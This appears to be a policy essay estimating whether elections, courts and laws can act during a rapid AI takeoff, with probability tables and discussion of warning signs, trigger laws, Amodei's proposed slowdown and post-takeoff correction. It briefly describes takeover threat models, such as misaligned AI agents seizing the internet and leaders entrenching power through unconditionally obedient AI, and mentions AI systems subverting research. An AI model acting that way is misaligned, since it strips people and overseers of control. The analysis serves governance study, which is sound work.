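The odds that a court rules before a takeoff ends depend mostly on how soon somebody sues, because courts have no fixed interval like the 24 months between House elections. The table shows how many months into a takeoff a plaintiff could wait to sue and still get an order before the takeoff ended.

| Length of takeoff | Preliminary injunction, at the pace of Anthropic's | Final trial court judgment, at the pace of Anthropic's | Supreme Court ruling, at the pace of the tariff case | Appeals court ruling, at the median pace |
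|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2 | Too short | Too short | Too short |
| 6 months | 5.2 | 0.4 | Too short | Too short |
| 12 months | 11.2 | 6.4 | 1.7 | Too short |
| 24 months | 23.2 | 18.4 | 13.7 | Too short |
| 36 months | 35.2 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 5.6 |

A three-month takeoff leaves time for an interim order but almost certainly not for a final ruling. If the public needed two months to notice the takeoff, a plaintiff would have about six days left to sue. The Supreme Court could in theory rule as quickly as it did in 1952 if somebody sued within the first five weeks. But the facts would have to be as clear as they were when Truman seized the steel mills, and if the takeoff began in July, the justices would have to return from their summer break to hear the case.

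In a twelve-month takeoff, the Supreme Court could give a final ruling on a public act of government if the injured party sued within about seven weeks, or by late August for a takeoff that began on 1 July 2027, and every court hurried. A dispute about a company's private conduct would probably still be in discovery when the takeoff ended. Even in a three-year takeoff, an ordinary case would get through a court of appeals only if the plaintiff sued in the first five or six months, and a case that needed a trial could take longer.

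## Acting before the jump, slowing it, or reversing it afterwards

Counting only the elections, laws and rulings that fall within a takeoff assumes that nobody can act before it starts, change how long it lasts, or repair anything after it ends. Each of these assumptions is open to dispute.

### Seeing it coming

Institutions can act before a takeoff starts. If voters and officials recognise the signs *W* months ahead, and the takeoff lasts *D* months, the chance of a federal general election between the warning and the end of the takeoff is (*D* + *W*) / 24, capped at one. A year's warning raises the chance for a six-month takeoff from 25% to 75%. It also lets legislators hold hearings and draft bills before the takeoff starts.

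One warning has arguably come already, in METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. That was two days after the midterms, so voters who want to respond to it at a federal general election will have to wait two years, although the Congress they just elected can act on it from January.

The public may never see a clearer sign. In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson argued that a software-driven takeoff would be the hardest kind to govern. Data centres take months or years to build, and people nearby can see them and object. Better algorithms need no new buildings, so a company might make ten years of progress in one without outsiders understanding what was happening.

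Davidson also thinks companies might keep their best systems to themselves. A company trying to get ahead of its rivals might use most of its computing power to build the next model rather than to serve customers. A model that writes excellent software may also be excellent at hacking, which gives companies and governments another reason to restrict it. Anthropic reportedly limited access to Claude Mythos for this reason. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. A delay that long would outlast a three-month takeoff.

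*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that the possibility justified preparing now. The report ranks research tasks by difficulty, from software engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting research strategy. Outsiders had several benchmarks for software engineering and a few for experiments, but the authors knew of none for ideas or strategy. Evidence that AI could do the hardest tasks might therefore appear only shortly before it could do every task.

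Outsiders also depended on what companies chose to publish about their own use of AI, which Toner and colleagues found patchy. Collecting this information takes effort, publishing it can help rivals, and a company may prefer to publish whatever attracts investors. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did little to fill the gaps. More data might not end the disagreement about the speed of AI progress, either. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools.

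METR's study has since supplied some of the missing evidence for one company, with that company's consent and redactions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such evidence regularly. Its measures include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide research spending between people and computing, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Companies could report the sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

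The US government might be able to demand some of this under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act, so officials might not have to wait for Congress. Toner and colleagues warn, though, that a strict legal duty could backfire. Companies now tell officials some things informally, and their lawyers might stop that.

### Rules that start by themselves

A legislature can pass a law in advance that imposes a duty only when an AI system reaches a stated level of ability. The law has to name the ability, the test for it, who runs the test and what the developer must do if a model passes. It might say that once a model can do a month of research unaided, its developer must stop using it to build other models until an agency approves the safeguards. The duty would apply on the day the model passed, even if Congress was in recess. The correction lag would shrink to the time needed to test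 the model and enforce the rule.

Deciding beforehand also gives people time to think. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Chan and colleagues worry that rapid AI progress could similarly push officials into adopting restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

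AI companies already have voluntary rules of this kind. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, calls them "if-then commitments" and compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds flaws. He accepts that they are often vague, because a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop.

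A company that can improve its own commitments can also weaken them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs for it, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model with third-level protections but had not published detailed warning signs for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level.

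A company can't rewrite a law this way, but a law's requirements will never take effect if nobody can measure whether its threshold has been reached. Suppose Congress had required extra safeguards once AI progress at a company reached twice its earlier pace. METR's plausible range for Anthropic extended well above and below that figure, so neither the company nor a regulator could have shown whether the duty applied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a policy framework from OpenAI, arguing that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, depend on earlier steps that the framework doesn't spell out.

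The developer is usually best placed to run the test, but it loses time and money if its model passes. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds in July 2026. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts anyone could write a reporting requirement that a determined developer couldn't game. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would help, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them the kind of access employees have. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but not fully kept that promise, partly to protect trade secrets.

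Occasional checks may also be too slow. METR's study took twelve weeks from its first day at Anthropic to publication. A similar study that began on the first day of a three-month takeoff would come out about a week before the takeoff ended. A rule that covered only released models would miss a takeoff inside a company. The EU AI Act might not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

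Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that officials can't avoid contested judgements about which models to block while the science of risk assessment is so young. Inspectors can count chips without judging what a model can do, though they would still have to work out which chips were being used for research.

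Some preparations can wait, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that superintelligence will solve some problems for people, provided that it does what they intend. But it can't help with problems that arrive before it does, and people have to start on institutional reforms and power-sharing agreements beforehand. A company has much more reason to promise to share the gains while it doesn't know whether it will win the race than after it has won. On this reasoning, before a takeoff an agency needs to have the power to inspect and block models, but it could revise its tests during the takeoff, with AI's help.

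Governments could also prepare to use AI themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to remove bureaucratic obstacles to this in advance. Davidson imagines AI systems that learn what each government needs, explore thousands of possible agreements in a day and leave the final decision to human leaders. Such systems could make drafting a law or treaty much faster, but they wouldn't bring an election forward.

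### Buying an extra year

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In September 2026 he proposed slowing AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

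Amodei says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can, so researchers could use the extra time to study those dangers. He also wants more time for public deliberation. He is asking companies to take long enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

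If twelve extra months fall within the takeoff, the chance of a federal general election during it rises by 50 percentage points, to at most 100%, and the chance of a presidential election rises by 25 points. The table shows each chance without and then with the extra year. As before, it assumes a popular law takes four and a half months from the first day of a new Congress.

| Length without slowing | Federal general election | New Congress elected and in office | Popular law from that Congress | President elected and in office |
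|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% → 63% | 4% → 54% | 0% → 35% | 1% → 26% |
| 6 months | 25% → 75% | 17% → 67% | 0% → 48% | 7% → 32% |
| 12 months | 50% → 100% | 42% → 92% | 23% → 73% | 20% → 45% |
| 24 months | 100% → 100% | 92% → 100% | 73% → 100% | 45% → 70% |

The extra year makes the biggest difference to takeoffs of a year or less. If a takeoff would have lasted three months, the chance of a new Congress taking office during it rises from almost zero to slightly better than even. But even if it would have lasted twelve months, the chance of a newly elected president taking office during it is still less than even.

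The timing of a slowdown also matters. Suppose a twelve-month takeoff was due to begin on 1 July 2027, too early to include the 2028 election. Developers could stretch it to 24 months or postpone its start by a year. Either way, it would end on 1 July 2029, more than five months after the next president took office. But on election day the stretched takeoff would be about two-thirds over, and the postponed one about a third over. Stretching the takeoff would therefore let voters see more of what AI could do before they voted, but leave them less of the takeoff to influence.

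The measures Amodei has since proposed would gain much less than a year. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that include a speed limit on AI improving itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

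Lifland has modelled how much such waits would delay a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. The last two columns give approximate figures derived from his median estimates.

| Waiting period | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Extra time between them | Added chance of a federal general election between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 points |
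| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.5 to 3 months | 6 to 13 points |

Even these figures may be too high. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Outsiders cannot independently check either measure. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. The 14-day wait also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

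### Rivals who might not wait

The main objection to slowing down is that other developers would carry on. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within the lead over Chinese models, but a year could use it up. If a Chinese company then reached superintelligence first, American voters would have gained an election during their own companies' takeoff but would have no say over the Chinese takeoff, which would matter more.

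Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to slow down while protecting the US lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and making models harder to steal. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to agree on standards among themselves, though he concedes that some coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

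Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If China refused to slow down, he would resume research as slowly as the race allowed. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested it might be good to start with domestic rules, although the group's earlier plan had put an international agreement first.

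thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push the technology much further by itself. A company can catch up quickly by copying a leader's methods and then slow down when there is nobody left to copy. If that describes China's developers, a lead of six to 12 months could pay for a slowdown of more than six to 12 months.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September essay. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is far less than an agreement to slow down. Davidson thinks China might accept such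 an agreement because it is behind and would gain some say over the most powerful systems. At the time of his interview, he thought it was too early for a pause, but he wanted the terms ready before a crisis because they would take so long to negotiate.

### Correcting course afterwards

Democracies often correct their mistakes late. The United States banned alcohol nationwide in January 1920 and didn't lift the ban until December 1933. Opponents had those years to organise, win elections and change the Constitution. Voters could respond in the same way after a takeoff, as long as elections still took place and people obeyed the winners. They couldn't undo some harms, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of control over AI, but they could correct most other mistakes until the people in power became impossible to remove.

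Leaders can't easily make themselves irremovable today because they depend on other people. Davidson points out that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that officials can question a doubtful instruction or carry it out slowly. An AI system that always obeyed wouldn't refuse, question or delay. To entrench themselves this way, leaders would have to replace enough soldiers and officials with AI to govern without the rest, and make the AI loyal to them rather than to the law. They would also need to be safe from rivals with comparable AI, at home or abroad.

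People who expect this to take years emphasise physical limits, such as the need to build robots and drones in factories. An AI system that excels at AI research might also need new data, or slow trial and error, to become good at other work. Toner and colleagues say this could leave a gap between automation inside companies and large effects outside them, which would give governments time to act. Davidson's 2023 estimate that businesses would need about ten years to adopt AI for nearly all their work also suggests such a gap. If replacing soldiers and officials took even two years, a federal general election would certainly fall within that time, however short the takeoff.

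Entrenchment could come much sooner if it didn't need many robots. Davidson imagines the head of a company directing millions of superintelligent systems to manipulate democratic institutions or organise something like a coup. Governments might also quickly replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and he sees an early version of this in DOGE, Elon Musk's drive to cut the federal bureaucracy. In his September essay, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet without robots. That could make resistance much harder to organise, though it would fall short of governing a country.

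The number of parties able to resist would depend partly on the type of explosion. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States. If the explosion also required better chips, the leaders would need cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips and that no other company can match. But refusing to sell more of them would do little to stop a software explosion that ran on existing chips.

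Davidson also suggests a more drastic measure that would work immediately, which is to give allied governments "kill switches" for American data centres so that the United States couldn't cut them off from advanced AI. The switches might also help those governments resist an American leader who refused to leave office, but Washington would have to agree to them first. Davidson also wants any AI that replaces officials to be able to refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres across democratic countries and keep the best AI available to many parties. These safeguards would be much harder to introduce once one group had control.

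If a twelve-month takeoff began in July 2027, the winner of the 2028 presidential election would take office almost seven months after it ended. That would be early enough if entrenchment took several years. If a leader could become entrenched by April 2028, the election would be too late, and so would a law that took effect in May, even though the takeoff would continue for weeks after that.
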